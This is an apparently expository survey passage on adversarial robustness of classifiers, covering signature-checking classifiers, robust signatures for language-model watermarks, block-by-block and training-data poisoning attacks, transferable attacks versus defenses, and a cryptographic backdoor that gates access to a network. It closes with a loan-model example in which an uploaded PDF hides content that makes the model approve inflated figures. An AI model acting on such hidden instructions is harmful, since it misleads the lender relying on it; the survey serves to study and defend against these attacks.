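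Accidental noise has the same effect as an attack. In the earlier signed-digit example, the error-correcting code protects only the key, leaving 784 image bits and 512 signature bits exposed. If a noisy channel flips each bit independently with probability 1/1,000, all 1,296 exposed bits stay unchanged with probability 0.999¹²⁹⁶, or about 27%. The classifier rejects the other 73% of images, though a person could easily read nearly all of them. At one flip per 10,000 bits, it still rejects about 12%.

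Encoding the image and the signature with the same kind of code as the key would let the classifier recover the whole instance after any noise or attack within the budget. This would remove the gap between bounded and unbounded attackers, because neither could change what the classifier recovers. The list-decoding task from 2022 preserves the gap because its code keeps the genuine signed bit readable but lets an unbounded attacker add a forged one.

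### Signatures that tolerate small changes

Another possible remedy is a signature that stays valid when the message changes slightly. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) defines and constructs such signatures for use in watermarks, which are hidden marks in generated text that let others check which model produced it. Earlier forgery-resistant watermarks signed one block of text and hid the signature in the next, so changing a single bit of the signed block could destroy the mark.

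The definition starts from a rule for when two messages count as close, such as differing in at most a fraction δ of their bits. An efficient attacker receives the public key, obtains signatures on messages of their choice, and outputs a message ζ with a signature σ. A scheme is robust if, except with negligible probability,

Verify accepts (ζ, σ) ⇔ the signer issued σ for some message y that is close to ζ.

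The right-to-left direction of the condition makes the signature tolerate small changes, and the left-to-right direction rules out forgeries on messages far from everything the signer signed with σ. If "close" means "equal", the definition reduces to strong unforgeability, which counts even a new signature on an already signed message as a forgery. Lin and colleagues also define recoverable signatures, for which an algorithm reconstructs the original y from ζ and σ.

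The recoverable construction for Hamming distance adds a short digest of the message to an ordinary signature.

1. The signer computes a digest of y with two parts. One is the syndrome of y under a linear error-correcting code, a short string that helps to locate changed bits. The other is a collision-resistant hash, for which no efficient algorithm can find two inputs with the same output.
2. The signer signs the digest with an ordinary, strongly unforgeable scheme. The robust signature consists of the digest and this ordinary signature.
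3. The verifier checks the ordinary signature and computes the syndrome of ζ. The difference between the two syndromes depends only on the positions where ζ and y differ, so the decoder can list the small sets of flips that would explain it. The hash identifies the set that turns ζ back into y.

Combining syndromes with hashes has roots in earlier work on noise from computationally limited channels, including that of Micali and colleagues.

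A forger can succeed in two ways. They can submit a digest and ordinary signature that the signer never issued together, which breaks the ordinary signature scheme. Or they can reuse an issued pair with a message that is far from the signed one, which breaks the security of the digest.

Lin and colleagues prove that such signatures can tolerate any constant fraction δ < 1/2 of flipped bits, assuming only collision-resistant hash functions and strongly unforgeable ordinary signatures. For constant δ, the robust signature's length is a constant fraction of the message length n, and that fraction grows with δ. If δ shrinks as n grows, the signature needs only on the order of δ·n·log n bits, plus the lengths of the hash and the ordinary signature.

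To correct up to 20 flipped pixels in a 784-bit image of a digit, a BCH code (a standard error-correcting code) needs a syndrome of 10 bits per flip, or 200 bits. Together with a 256-bit hash and an Ed25519 signature, this makes the robust signature 968 bits long, compared with 512 for the ordinary one.

This would solve part of the availability problem in the signed-digit task. The classifier could recover the original image and apply h to that, so flipping 20 pixels would not change its answer. The recovery step is essential because a classifier that only checked for closeness, and then applied h to the altered image, would accept the 20-flip change that fools h. An efficient attacker could then win without forging anything.

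The signature must still arrive unaltered, so flipping one bit of σ again produces ⋆. In their watermark, Lin and colleagues address this by hiding each signature in the next block of text with an encoding that survives small edits. Protecting σ in the same way would eliminate the gap on the signed digits. If at most 20 pixels change, the syndrome uniquely determines the original image, so even an unbounded attacker could not change the classifier's answer. The error-correcting part of the digest would then provide all the robustness.

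If σ remains exposed, the gap remains and the unbounded attack becomes simpler. The attacker picks an image x\* that h misclassifies and that lies within 20 flips of x, forges a robust signature on x\*, and replaces the old signature with it, without needing to change any pixels. From the genuine image and the forged signature, the classifier "recovers" x\* and gives the wrong label. The attack takes at most 968 flips, so the code that protects the key would have to withstand that many.

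The usefulness of robust signatures also depends on how they measure closeness. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Hamming distance may miss many of the ways people alter text to remove a watermark. It fits images poorly too, because an invisible change can flip many bits. Raising a pixel's brightness from 127 to 128, for example, changes all eight bits, from 01111111 to 10000000. Lin and colleagues discuss similar hashes for Euclidean distance between pixel values, but these rest on a recently proposed assumption and may be impractical with 256 brightness levels.

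Closeness is also hard to define by appearance. Lin and colleagues describe an attempt by Fairoze and colleagues, who assumed that a neural network could compress images so that two compressed versions are close exactly when the images look alike. When Fairoze and colleagues tested several candidate networks, they easily found images that looked different but whose compressed versions were close. A signature that accepts everything close by that measure would also accept those images.

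### What counts as an error

Garg and colleagues use corrupted-input success, which requires h(x′) ≠ c(x), where c is the true labeling rule. Other authors use error-region success, which compares the answer with the true label of the altered instance and requires h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

Corrupted-input success and error-region success agree whenever small changes cannot affect the true label, as is usually the case for photographs. They disagree on the one-bit task, where the forged instance belongs to the other class and the signature-checking classifier correctly labels it 1 − b. The attacker has won under corrupted-input success, but under error-region success the classifier has made no error, and its risk is 0 even against unbounded attackers.

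The following table adds two more definitions. The first, which Garg and colleagues attribute to Suggala and colleagues, requires that the true label stay the same and that the classifier get it wrong. The second, which Mahloujifar and Mahmoody discuss, ignores true labels and requires only that the classifier change its answer. In both examples, the unbounded attacker has forged a valid signature and the classifier was right about the original. A person can still recognize the altered digit.

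| Definition | The attacker wins if the answer on x′ | Signed bit changed from b to 1 − b | Signed digit with 20 altered pixels that fool h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | differs from the label of x | Win | Win |
| Error region | differs from the true label of x′ | No win | Win |
| Unchanged label | differs from the true label, which is the same for x and x′ | No win | Win |
| Prediction change | differs from the answer on x | Win | Win |

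Which definition suits the one-bit task depends on what the label is supposed to record. Suppose the bit is a customer's signed instruction to a bank, with 1 meaning "pay". The customer signs a 0, an attacker replaces it with a forged 1, and the bank's software approves the payment. This output is correct if the software is supposed to report the bit in the message that arrived, but wrong if it is supposed to report what the customer decided. Corrupted-input success counts the error under the second reading, which is the natural one for a signature because a signature is meant to connect a message to its sender.

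Error-region success also requires a true label for every string an attacker might submit. Many strings in the signed tasks have none. For example, flipping b and keeping the old signature produces a string that belongs to neither class. One can extend the labeling rule to return ⋆ on such strings, but on the one-bit task the extended rule is then the same function as the signature-checking classifier, so by this definition no attacker can make that classifier wrong at any budget.

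### Stable labels and robust classifiers

The choice of definition also limits which separations are possible. Error-region success compares a classifier's output on the perturbed input x′ with the true label c(x′), so the true labeling rule c never errs. Every task therefore has at least one classifier that no attack can defeat, however large the budget.

Under corrupted-input success, the true rule can fail only when the attacker can change the true label. Let p be the probability that a random test instance lies within the attacker's budget of a genuine instance with a different label. Suppose a classifier returns the true label on genuine instances and ⋆ on all other strings. An unbounded attacker beats it exactly when the test instance has such a neighbor, so the classifier's information-theoretic risk is p. Every classifier can therefore have an information-theoretic risk of at least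 1/2 only if p is at least 1/2. On the one-bit task, p is 1.

If classifiers may not output ⋆, the attacker can also erase the label instead of changing it. The midway attack does this by producing a string halfway between two genuine codewords. But if every string within the budget of an instance has that instance's true label, the true rule withstands every attack.

Unbounded attackers therefore cannot defeat every classifier on a task whose true label is stable under small changes. On the one-bit task they do defeat every classifier, but only by moving the instance into the other class. A critic can reasonably object that this isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, in which the altered input keeps its original class. Large signed photographs avoid this objection, but for them a separation between bounded and unbounded attackers can hold only for some classifiers, such as a particular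 trained network or those that an efficient learner can find.

These restricted separations are closer to practical concerns, because a company that deploys a classifier can't use a perfect labeling rule that no one can write down. But each separation applies only to a particular class of classifiers, and a better learning method or a larger model may lie outside that class.

### Instances with independent coordinates

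The distribution of the instances matters as much as the metric. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's theorem covers product distributions, in which an instance consists of n independent blocks. Each block may be a bit, a number or something larger. Examples include uniformly random bit strings and lists of independent Gaussian numbers. Hamming distance counts how many blocks the attacker changes.

Suppose a classifier errs on a fraction μ of unaltered instances, and an attacker wants to raise this to ρ. The theorem provides a polynomial-time attacker who does so while changing on average at most

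b = (2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

blocks. The attacker needs to be able to query the classifier and the true labeling rule and to draw further instances. Success here means error-region success. The bound limits the average number of changes, whereas Garg and colleagues set a strict maximum. By Markov's inequality, the attacker exceeds ten times the average in at most a tenth of cases, so a strict version of the bound costs a constant factor and a little success probability.

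Suppose a classifier takes a string of 10,000 fair coin tosses and errs exactly when at least 5,050 are heads, which happens about 16% of the time. The number of heads has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, so turning up to 150 tails into heads puts about 98% of strings in the error region. The theorem shows that a polynomial-time attacker can do something similar for error regions of any shape, provided they are not too small.

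The condition on the initial error μ matters because μ is in the denominator of the bound. If μ is constant, or shrinks no faster than the inverse of a power of log n, the attacker needs about √n changes, up to logarithmic factors. The bound stays below a constant fraction of n as long as μ shrinks more slowly than (log n)/√n. Once μ is around 1/√n, the bound is of order n, which is trivial because an attacker who can change every block can substitute an instance that the classifier gets wrong. Attackers with unlimited computing power can start from much smaller errors.

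With a million blocks, an initial error of 10% and a target of 99%, the bound is about 46,000 changes, or 4.6% of the blocks. With an initial error of 1%, it rises to 460,000. For a 784-pixel digit with an initial error of 2% and a target of 90%, the formula gives more than 4,800 changes. That is more than the number of pixels, so the theorem would give no guarantee even if the pixels were independent.

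### The block-by-block attack

The attacker reads the instance one block at a time. At each point, they estimate the chance of an error given the blocks fixed so far, with all later blocks random, by drawing many random completions and counting how often the classifier gets them wrong. The chance is μ at the start. Once every block is fixed, it is either 1 (an error) or 0 (a correct answer).

The attacker sets a threshold τ and handles each block as follows.

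1. If some value for the block would raise the chance of an error by at least τ, write that value.
2. If no value would do so, but the actual value lowers the chance by at least τ, replace it with a value that does not lower it.
3. Otherwise, leave the block alone.

Every replacement raises the chance of an error by at least τ compared with leaving the block alone or drawing it afresh. The chance can rise only from μ to 1, so the attacker makes at most (1 − μ)/τ replacements on average. Blocks left alone also change the chance, but each by less than τ, and on average they don't lower it. Over n blocks, these small random changes seldom add up to much more than τ√n. Ignoring errors in the estimates, the probability that the chance ends at 0 is at most exp(−μ²/(2nτ²)). The attacker can make this probability small by setting τ to a small constant fraction of μ/√n, which keeps the average number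 of replacements to order √n/μ.

This attack pursues error-region success, but Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out that the same tool also yields attacks that change the classifier's own prediction. If the classifier was right about the original instance, a changed prediction also counts as corrupted-input success, which is Garg and colleagues' definition, unless the new answer is ⋆. The difference in definitions therefore does not explain why the signed tasks resist computationally bounded attackers.

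### Why signed instances escape

The attack must complete a partly altered instance at random, which is easy when the blocks are independent. In a footnote, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that if the blocks are correlated, each untouched block has to be sampled conditional on the changes already made. This requirement may explain why the attack fails on signed instances.

Suppose the attacker reads the key, then the image, then the signature. After changing one pixel, the attacker needs completions that end in a valid signature on the altered image under the key already read, which requires forgery. If the attacker fills in random signature bits instead, nearly every completion fails verification, and the attacker can't use the estimates to tell which changes lead to an accepted wrong label.

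Reading the blocks in another order does not help the attacker. If the key comes last, the attacker can complete an altered image with their own key pair, but replacing the encoded key exceeds the perturbation budget.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody extend their attack to dependent blocks that are generated in sequence, each in response to the changes made so far. They have in mind coin-tossing protocols, in which several parties send messages in turn and later parties see what the attacker did to earlier messages. For signed images, the equivalent attacker would alter the picture before the signer signs it, so the signature would offer no protection.

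Signatures also don't help if the dependence stays within blocks. Suppose an instance consists of n separately signed bits, each with its own fresh key, and the distance counts how many signed messages the attacker changes. Each signed message is then an independent block, so the theorem applies to any classifier that errs often enough. The attacker can replace about √n messages with ones signed under new keys, without forging any signatures. In the signed-digit task, the metric instead counts individual bits, and replacing a key requires changing thousands of them.

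Training sets have the same structure, since their examples are independent of one another even if the parts of each example are not. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody use this to attack the training data of any deterministic, efficient learner. If a particular test instance is misclassified after 10% of training runs, the attacker can raise this to 99% by replacing, on average, about 46,000 of a million examples with other correctly labeled examples from the same distribution. Signing each example would not stop an attacker who could obtain enough further signed examples, because every replacement could carry a genuine signature.

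## What must be assumed, and what a separation proves in return

The signed tasks resist efficient attackers only if those attackers cannot forge signatures. Nobody has proved this for any signature scheme, so the separations rest on an assumption. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, efficient programs can find any solution they can check, and since they can check signatures, they could forge them. Garg and colleagues show how little they need to assume for their constructions, and they prove that some computational hardness is unavoidable.

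### One-way functions are enough

To invert a one-way function f, an algorithm is given f(x) for a random n-bit string x and must return any x′ with f(x′) = f(x). "Infeasible to invert" means that every polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with only negligible probability.

Garg and colleagues rely on John Rompel's 1990 theorem that secure signatures exist exactly when one-way functions do. A short argument shows that signatures imply one-way functions. Key generation turns a random string ρ into a verification key vk. Anyone who could invert this step could find a ρ′ that produces the same vk, along with a signing key sk′. By completeness, every signature made with sk′ passes under vk, so the inverter could sign any message. The map from ρ to vk must therefore be one-way if the scheme is unforgeable. Building signatures from an arbitrary one-way function is much harder, although Lamport's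 scheme does it easily for a single bit.

### What short signatures add

The main theorem of Garg and colleagues uses signatures whose length is only a power of log λ, where λ is the length of the verification key. To get signatures this short, they make a stronger assumption, that exponentially hard one-way functions exist. Inverting such a function on k-bit inputs takes about 2^(ck) steps for some constant c > 0.

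The method runs the signature scheme at a much smaller security parameter, such as k = (log₂ λ)². An attack then takes about λ^(c·log₂ λ) steps, still more than any polynomial in λ, while the signature length is polynomial in k and hence in log λ. The signer first hashes the message down to a similar length. An ordinary one-way function might not stay secure at such a small parameter. For example, if inverting it takes k^(log₂ k) steps, which is more than any polynomial in k, then at k = (log₂ λ)² it takes 2^(4(log₂ log₂ λ)²) steps. This grows more slowly than λ, so an efficient attacker could invert the function.

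Short signatures let an unbounded attacker succeed with very few bit flips. For example, suppose the encoded key has n = 2²⁰ bits, the code corrects a twentieth of them, and each signature has (log₂ n)² = 400 bits. An efficient attacker can flip about 52,000 bits and still fail, while an unbounded attacker needs only 400 more flips than it takes to fool the unsigned classifier.

A gap at equal budgets needs no such signatures. Garg and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their proof. An ordinary one-way function provides signatures of ℓ bits, where ℓ is polynomial in λ. Suppose b flips can fool the original classifier h, which has ordinary risk α, and the code corrects a fraction er of its bits. Before encoding the verification key, the designer pads it with enough zeros that the codeword has at least (b + ℓ)/er bits. The instance is still of polynomial size, so the forger in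 the proof still runs in polynomial time. At a budget of b + ℓ flips, efficient attackers win with probability at most α plus a negligible term, and unbounded attackers win at least as often as they beat h with b flips.

More padding widens the gap. If the codeword has n = ℓ¹⁰ bits, an unbounded attacker needs to flip about n^0.1 of them, while efficient attackers fail even when they can flip a constant fraction. Assuming exponential hardness only reduces the number of flips the unbounded attacker needs from a small power of n to a power of log n.

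Short signatures also make the attack easier. If ℓ = (log₂ λ)^c for a constant c, an attacker can try all 2^ℓ signatures in quasi-polynomial time, or 2 raised to a power of log λ. This is more than any polynomial but far less than 2^λ. The underlying task Q stays fixed as the keys grow, so finding an image that fools h adds only a constant amount of work. The attacker therefore doesn't need unbounded computation, and Garg and colleagues' construction with short signatures separates polynomial-time attackers from quasi-polynomial-time ones. With λ = 256 and ℓ = (log₂ 256)² = 64, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible signatures, compared with about 10⁷⁷ for a 256-bit signature.

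### From a gap to hard formulas

If P = NP, no efficient classifier whose description the attacker knows can have a gap. The attacker can check in polynomial time whether a given x′ wins, and so could also find a winning x′ in polynomial time whenever one exists. But P ≠ NP only means that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, which may be rare and hard to find. Garg and colleagues' Theorem 18 shows that a gap implies something stronger, that someone can generate hard instances at will.

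The instances are Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables using AND, OR and NOT. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true. A hard sampler for NP is a polynomial-time randomized program whose formulas meet two conditions:

- they are satisfiable, except with negligible probability;
- every polynomial-size circuit finds a satisfying assignment with only negligible probability.

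The theorem assumes that an efficient learner L has computational risk at most α and information-theoretic risk at least β at the same budget b. The gap β − α must be at least ε, where ε is at least the inverse of some polynomial in n. The theorem also assumes that an efficient program can draw examples from the task and check whether two instances are within distance b. Under these assumptions, a hard sampler for NP exists.

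The proof starts with a sampler S₁ that acts as the challenger in the security game.

1. Draw training examples and run L on them to obtain a classifier h.
2. Draw a test example (x, y).
3. Write a formula φ that is satisfiable exactly when some x′ wins against h on this example.
4. Output φ.

Step 3 uses the Cook–Levin theorem, which turns any polynomial-time check into a formula of polynomial size, with extra variables for the intermediate results. The second-bit classifier from the background section gives a small case. For the vertical bar 010010010 and a budget of one flip, an attacker wins only by setting the second bit to 0 and leaving the rest alone. The formula is

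¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄ ∧ x₅ ∧ ¬x₆ ∧ ¬x₇ ∧ x₈ ∧ ¬x₉,

and its only solution is the adversarial example 000010010. Anyone can solve this one, just as anyone can attack that classifier.

The formula must also include the condition h(x′) ≠ ⋆, which the printed proof leaves out. Without it, anyone could satisfy the formula for a signature-checking classifier by flipping one bit of the signature.

S₁'s formulas are satisfiable with probability at least β. An efficient program that solved them would be an efficient attacker, so any such program solves them with probability at most α, up to a negligible term. A hard sampler needs a wider gap, with the first probability close to 1 and the second close to 0.

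### Amplifying the gap

A second sampler, S₂, draws k = n/ε² formulas from S₁ and combines them into one. A solver satisfies the combined formula by solving at least a fraction τ = (α + β)/2 of the k formulas. Garg and colleagues assume that the sampler can compute τ, or some other threshold clearly between α and β.

With α = 0.3, β = 0.9 and n = 100, S₂ draws 278 formulas and requires solutions to 167 of them. On average, about 250 are satisfiable, and the probability that fewer than 167 are satisfiable is at most e^(−n/4), or about 10⁻¹¹.

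An efficient solver solves at most 30% of the formulas on average, but this does not make a score of 60% extremely unlikely. The solver receives all the formulas together, so it might solve many of them or none. For example, it would average 30% if it solved 60% of them half the time and none the rest of the time.

The proof therefore establishes a weaker bound, that efficient solvers succeed on S₂'s formulas with probability at most 1 − ε/3. Suppose one did better. Someone who wants to solve a single formula φ′ from S₁ can generate k − 1 others, insert φ′ at a random position and run the solver on the combination. The solver cannot tell which formula is φ′, so it solves φ′ with probability at least

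τ(1 − ε/3) ≥ α + ε/2 − ε/3 = α + ε/6,

which is more than any efficient algorithm can achieve.

The final sampler combines on the order of n/ε independent formulas from S₂ and requires solutions to all of them. They are still all satisfiable, except with negligible probability. If the attempts were independent, the chance of solving 3n/ε of them would be at most (1 − ε/3)^(3n/ε), which is below e^(−n). A solver that sees them all together need not treat them independently, so the proof uses an amplification lemma instead. The lemma follows from the argument that Andrew Yao used in 1982 to strengthen weak one-way functions, and it makes the solver's success negligible. (Its printed statement bounds the solver's success on one formula by ε, where the proof needs 1 − ε.)

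### Secrets inside the classifier

The formula φ contains a full description of h, but the attacker in Garg and colleagues' game can only query h. This difference doesn't matter for a fixed classifier, because the attackers include every polynomial-size circuit, and some of those have h built in. It does matter for a learner, as a simple example shows.

Let each instance consist of 2ℓ + 1 copies of the label followed by a random ℓ-bit string u. The learner stores the string u from its first training example as a secret k. Its classifier outputs the majority vote of the copies, or the opposite if u = k. The attacker can flip at most ℓ bits, too few to change the vote.

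An unbounded attacker queries the classifier with every possible u until the answer changes, which happens at u = k, then writes k over the original string and wins. An attacker limited to s queries finds k with probability at most about s/2^ℓ, which is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ for ℓ = 128 and a trillion queries. This gap would exist even if P = NP.

Theorem 18 therefore applies to learners only in the stricter version of the game, where the attacker sees the whole classifier. It covers the signature-checking classifiers because they contain no secret. In the stricter version, an unconditional proof of a gap for any efficient learner on data that an efficient program can generate would also prove P ≠ NP. Real photographs do not come from such a program, but Garg and colleagues note that a generative model could serve as one for the images it generates.

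### Why this falls short of one-way functions

A one-way function requires a way to generate hard problems together with a solution to each. The hard sampler produces formulas that almost always have solutions, but it need not produce a solution along with the formula.

Let f be the function that turns the sampler's random bits r into its formula. Someone who inverts f learns a training set and a test example that lead to that formula, but not an adversarial example. If the sampler output r with every formula, f would be trivial to invert, but the formulas might be just as hard to solve. They could stay hard, for example, if the classifier's adversarial examples are known to exist only from a counting argument.

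The signed tasks do not have this problem. In the one-bit task, whoever draws an example briefly holds the signing key and could sign the opposite bit before discarding it. The same random bits then determine both the test example and a winning change to it. An attacker who could invert the map from those bits to the example would obtain a key that can sign the opposite bit, so the map must be one-way. The same holds for any separation in which an efficient program can generate test examples together with winning changes.

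Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness yields one-way functions in general. Their theorem reduces this to a long-standing question in complexity theory, whether average-case hardness of NP implies one-way functions. Pessiland is the name for a hypothetical world where NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. By contrast, Degwekar and colleagues' result about limits on the learner does yield one-way functions.

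### Attacks that beat every defender

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) derives something closer to a cryptographic tool, but from a different game, in which the attacker sends a batch of q inputs that may lie any distance from ordinary data. A transferable attack efficiently produces batches that no defender up to a stated circuit size can tell from ordinary data, and each such defender mislabels more than a fraction 2ε of the batch. This happens even though a classifier with error ε is learnable.

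Such an attack yields two distributions, one of ordinary batches and one of attack batches. Circuits of limited size can sample both but cannot tell them apart. The distributions are still statistically far apart, because anyone who knew the true labels could see that a good classifier errs more often on the attack batches. Cryptographers call this an EFID pair (efficiently samplable, statistically far, computationally indistinguishable). In 1990 Oded Goldreich proved that such pairs, in their standard form, exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do, and those exist exactly when one-way functions do.

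Głuch and colleagues caution that this equivalence may not carry over, because sampling their pair requires examples from the learning task, which may have no efficient sampler. Their result also doesn't answer Garg and colleagues' question, because it assumes an efficient attack that succeeds, whereas in a separation the efficient attacks fail.

Their main theorem says that every learnable classification task has at least one of a transferable attack, a defense, or a watermark. A defense is a classifier with a test that raises an alarm when a batch of inputs makes the classifier err too often. A watermark is a model with hidden test inputs. Someone who copies the model answers them badly, but someone who trains their own model answers them well. If learning takes circuits of size S, the defense and the watermark hold against opponents of size up to roughly √S/log S.

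### Simple rules and unbounded attackers

Głuch and colleagues prove that some tasks have a defense even against unbounded attackers. Their condition on these tasks involves the VC dimension of a class of labeling rules, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. For example, rules that label a number as 1 if it exceeds some threshold, and as 0 otherwise, have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives the smaller of two numbers the label 1 and the larger the label 0.

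If the true rule belongs to a known class whose VC dimension is polynomial in n, a defender of size polynomial in n/ε can withstand attackers of any size.

1. The defender draws N labeled examples, finds a rule f in the class that fits them all, and shows f to the attacker.
2. The attacker returns a batch of N inputs.
3. The defender runs Rejectron, a 2020 algorithm by Goldwasser and others, on the examples and the batch. It marks the inputs that it declines to label.
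4. The defender raises an alarm if Rejectron marks more than a fraction 2ε/3 of the batch.

The alarm sounds when Rejectron marks more than 2ε/3 of a batch. With high probability, Rejectron marks at most ε/2 of an ordinary batch, so there is no false alarm. On any batch, even one the attacker chose, f's errors on unmarked inputs make up at most ε/2 of the batch. If there is no alarm, f is therefore wrong on at most 2ε/3 + ε/2 of the inputs. With ε = 6%, Rejectron marks at most 3% of an ordinary batch, the alarm sounds above 4%, and an attacker who avoids it causes errors on at most 7% of the inputs.

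The batch size N grows as 1/ε³, so halving ε makes the batch eight times as large. The running time also depends on the assumption that an efficient circuit can find a rule in the class that fits the data. Some classes with a small VC dimension have no such circuit.

The guarantee covers whole batches, so it does not protect individual inputs. An attacker can hide one adversarial input among thousands of ordinary ones without setting off the alarm, and in Garg and colleagues' game one such input is enough to win. Errors are also measured against the true label of the submitted input. In the one-bit signed task, the class containing only the rule "copy the visible bit" has VC dimension 0, so the defense applies. But under that rule a forged instance with the opposite bit does not count as an error, so the defense does not contradict the separation.

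Transferable attacks therefore require more complicated tasks, and Głuch and colleagues build such a task with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The inputs are points on a circle, and a line through the center separates the two labels. Half of the examples are encrypted. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, picks a point near it and encrypts that point, so the defender cannot tell that it is hard to classify.

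With ε = 0.01, an attacker with resources of around 1/ε = 100 defeats defenders with resources of up to a small constant times 1/ε² = 10,000. The best such defender still mislabels about 10ε², or 0.1%, of all points. Those errors lie near the line, so the defender mislabels about 10% of the attacker's encrypted points. Since half of the batch is unencrypted, the overall error is about 5%, above the threshold of 2%. The encrypted examples have many valid answers, so this task lies outside the main theorem, which covers tasks with one correct label per input.

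### More computation for one side

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* removes the watermark from the three-way choice. Take any classification task that circuits of size √S/(4 log S) can learn. Then at least one of these exists:

- a transferable attack of size O(S) that beats every defender of size o(√S);
- a defense of size O(S) that withstands every attacker of size o(√S).

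The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game in which each side chooses a small circuit. The defender's payoff is higher when it labels the attacker's input correctly or flags it at a different rate from ordinary inputs. The game has a value by von Neumann's minimax theorem, and each side can come close to it by choosing at random from a short list of circuits. If the value is low, the attacker's list is a transferable attack, and if it is high, the defender can build a defense. The list needs about s·log s circuits of size s, so the winning side needs a circuit of size about s², up to logarithmic factors, to contain them all.

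The resulting defense can be weak. For one choice of parameters in the paper, either the published classifier errs on fewer than 25% of the attacker's inputs, or the flagging rates differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. If about half of all inputs are flagged, detecting a difference that small takes on the order of a hundred million inputs.

The paper also builds a transferable attack from ordinary public-key encryption. An ordinary instance of the task contains a public key, a bit y and an encryption of y, and its label is y. The attacker instead encrypts a random bit and puts an independent random bit beside it. The true label is the encrypted bit, so every efficient defender is wrong about half the time and cannot detect the attack. The task resembles the one-bit signed task in reverse, because anyone can produce a pair but only the key holder can check whether its parts match, whereas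 anyone can check a signed pair but only the key holder can produce a matching one.

For generative tasks, where one input may have many valid answers, the choice between attack and defense can fail when the gap in computation is just below quadratic. In the paper's example, each valid answer must advance a long step-by-step computation. An attacker can feed a published model its own answers until it fails, then submit an encrypted version of the input it failed on. A defender who continues the computation after receiving the input can still answer. The proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, including identity-based homomorphic encryption, a much stronger assumption than one-way functions.

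The table compares these models with the game behind the signed tasks.

| | Garg and colleagues | Głuch and colleagues | *Does More Compute …?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs the attacker may submit | Within b flips of a test instance | Any | Any |
| Inputs per game | One | A batch | One in the classification theorem |
| Correct answer | Label of the original instance | True label of the submitted input | Valid answer to the submitted input |
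| Sign of tampering | ⋆ on that instance | Alarm for the batch | Difference in flagging rates |
| What an attacker on a defense sees | Answers to queries | Full classifier | Full classifier and flagging rule |
| Limits on computation | Polynomial or none | Stated circuit sizes, or none | Stated circuit sizes |

Because of these differences, neither of the later theorems implies or rules out a separation in Garg and colleagues' sense. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* also overstates their 2020 result when it says that no classifier is robust against unbounded attackers. The 2020 theorems cover only particular classifiers or those that an efficient learner can produce.

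## Experiments and signed data in use

Evidence beyond the proofs could come from experiments on signed classifiers or from systems that already check signatures on real files.

### Why running time cannot show a gap

An experiment could put a lower bound on the information-theoretic risk without unbounded computation. The experimenter would keep each test example's signing key instead of discarding it, find an altered image that fools the classifier, sign that image with the key, and check that the total number of flips is within the budget. Each success proves that a winning change exists, so the risk is at least the success rate.

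Computational risk is much harder to measure because it covers every efficient attacker, and an experiment can only run known attacks. A long running time shows that one attack is slow, but a faster one may exist. There are about 10³⁹ ways to flip 20 pixels of a 784-pixel digit, so an attacker who tried them one by one would never finish. But a method that uses the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to each pixel, might find a damaging set in seconds. The unsigned classifier would seem to have a gap too if an experiment ran only the first attack.

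Testing short signatures doesn't show whether longer ones can be forged quickly. At a million checks per second, trying every 20-bit signature takes about a second, every 40-bit signature about 13 days, and every 64-bit signature about 585,000 years. These times are for exhaustive search, so they would be the same even if someone had already found a faster way to forge signatures. The evidence against faster methods comes from cryptographers' failed attempts to find one.

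Failed attacks on a classifier are weaker evidence, because many defenses have withstood the known attacks and then failed against new ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two fields can help each other, describes research on adversarial examples as a cycle of breaks and patches.

### A signature checker beside an image classifier

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, combined a signature checker with a trained classifier for a different purpose, to control who can use the model. Their system runs the checker in parallel with ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and handles each request as follows.

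1. The user submits a batch of images together with a signing key.
2. The system turns a small corner of the first image into a message and signs it with that key.
3. The checker tests the signature under the authorized user's verification key.
4. If the signature passes, the user receives the network's answers. If it fails, the system uses a keyed hash to pick a class for each image and swaps that class's score with the highest one, which usually makes the answer wrong.

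They tested this on two standard collections of photographs.

| Images | Classes | Accuracy with a valid key | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.26% | 9.91% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 80.11% | 0.09% |

Accuracy is exactly that of the network alone when the key is valid, and about that of random guessing otherwise.

Ngo and colleagues timed only a setup that hides the signature in an image's pixels, where extracting the signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image. Authentication skips extraction, and they do not report how much time it adds. Their signature scheme, Dilithium2, is meant to withstand quantum computers, but its signatures are 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 for Ed25519. With Dilithium2, each signature on the signed digits would grow from 512 bits to 19,360, and the code protecting the key would have to withstand at least that many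 flips to preserve the gap.

The check sits outside the trained network, as in Garg and colleagues' construction, so retraining the network does not affect it. But anyone who obtains a copy of the whole system can delete the check and keep the network. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their schemes work only if outsiders can query the model but not access its internals. Garg and colleagues don't face this problem because their attacker controls the input and the defender runs the classifier.

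The experiment does not test robustness. The system signs whatever image arrives, so an adversarial image passes the check whether an authorized user submitted it or someone altered the image in transit. Users also send their signing keys with each request, so the key works like a password. The results confirm that a separate checker can leave a network's accuracy intact, but this already follows from the design.

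### Inputs from authenticated sources

A proposal in the survey by Allen and colleagues is closer to the signed tasks. In their example, a lender uses a model to decide on loans from financial documents that applicants upload. An applicant named Bob does not qualify with his real bank statements, so he uploads an altered PDF. Content in the file that a loan officer cannot see makes the model read inflated figures and approve the loan.

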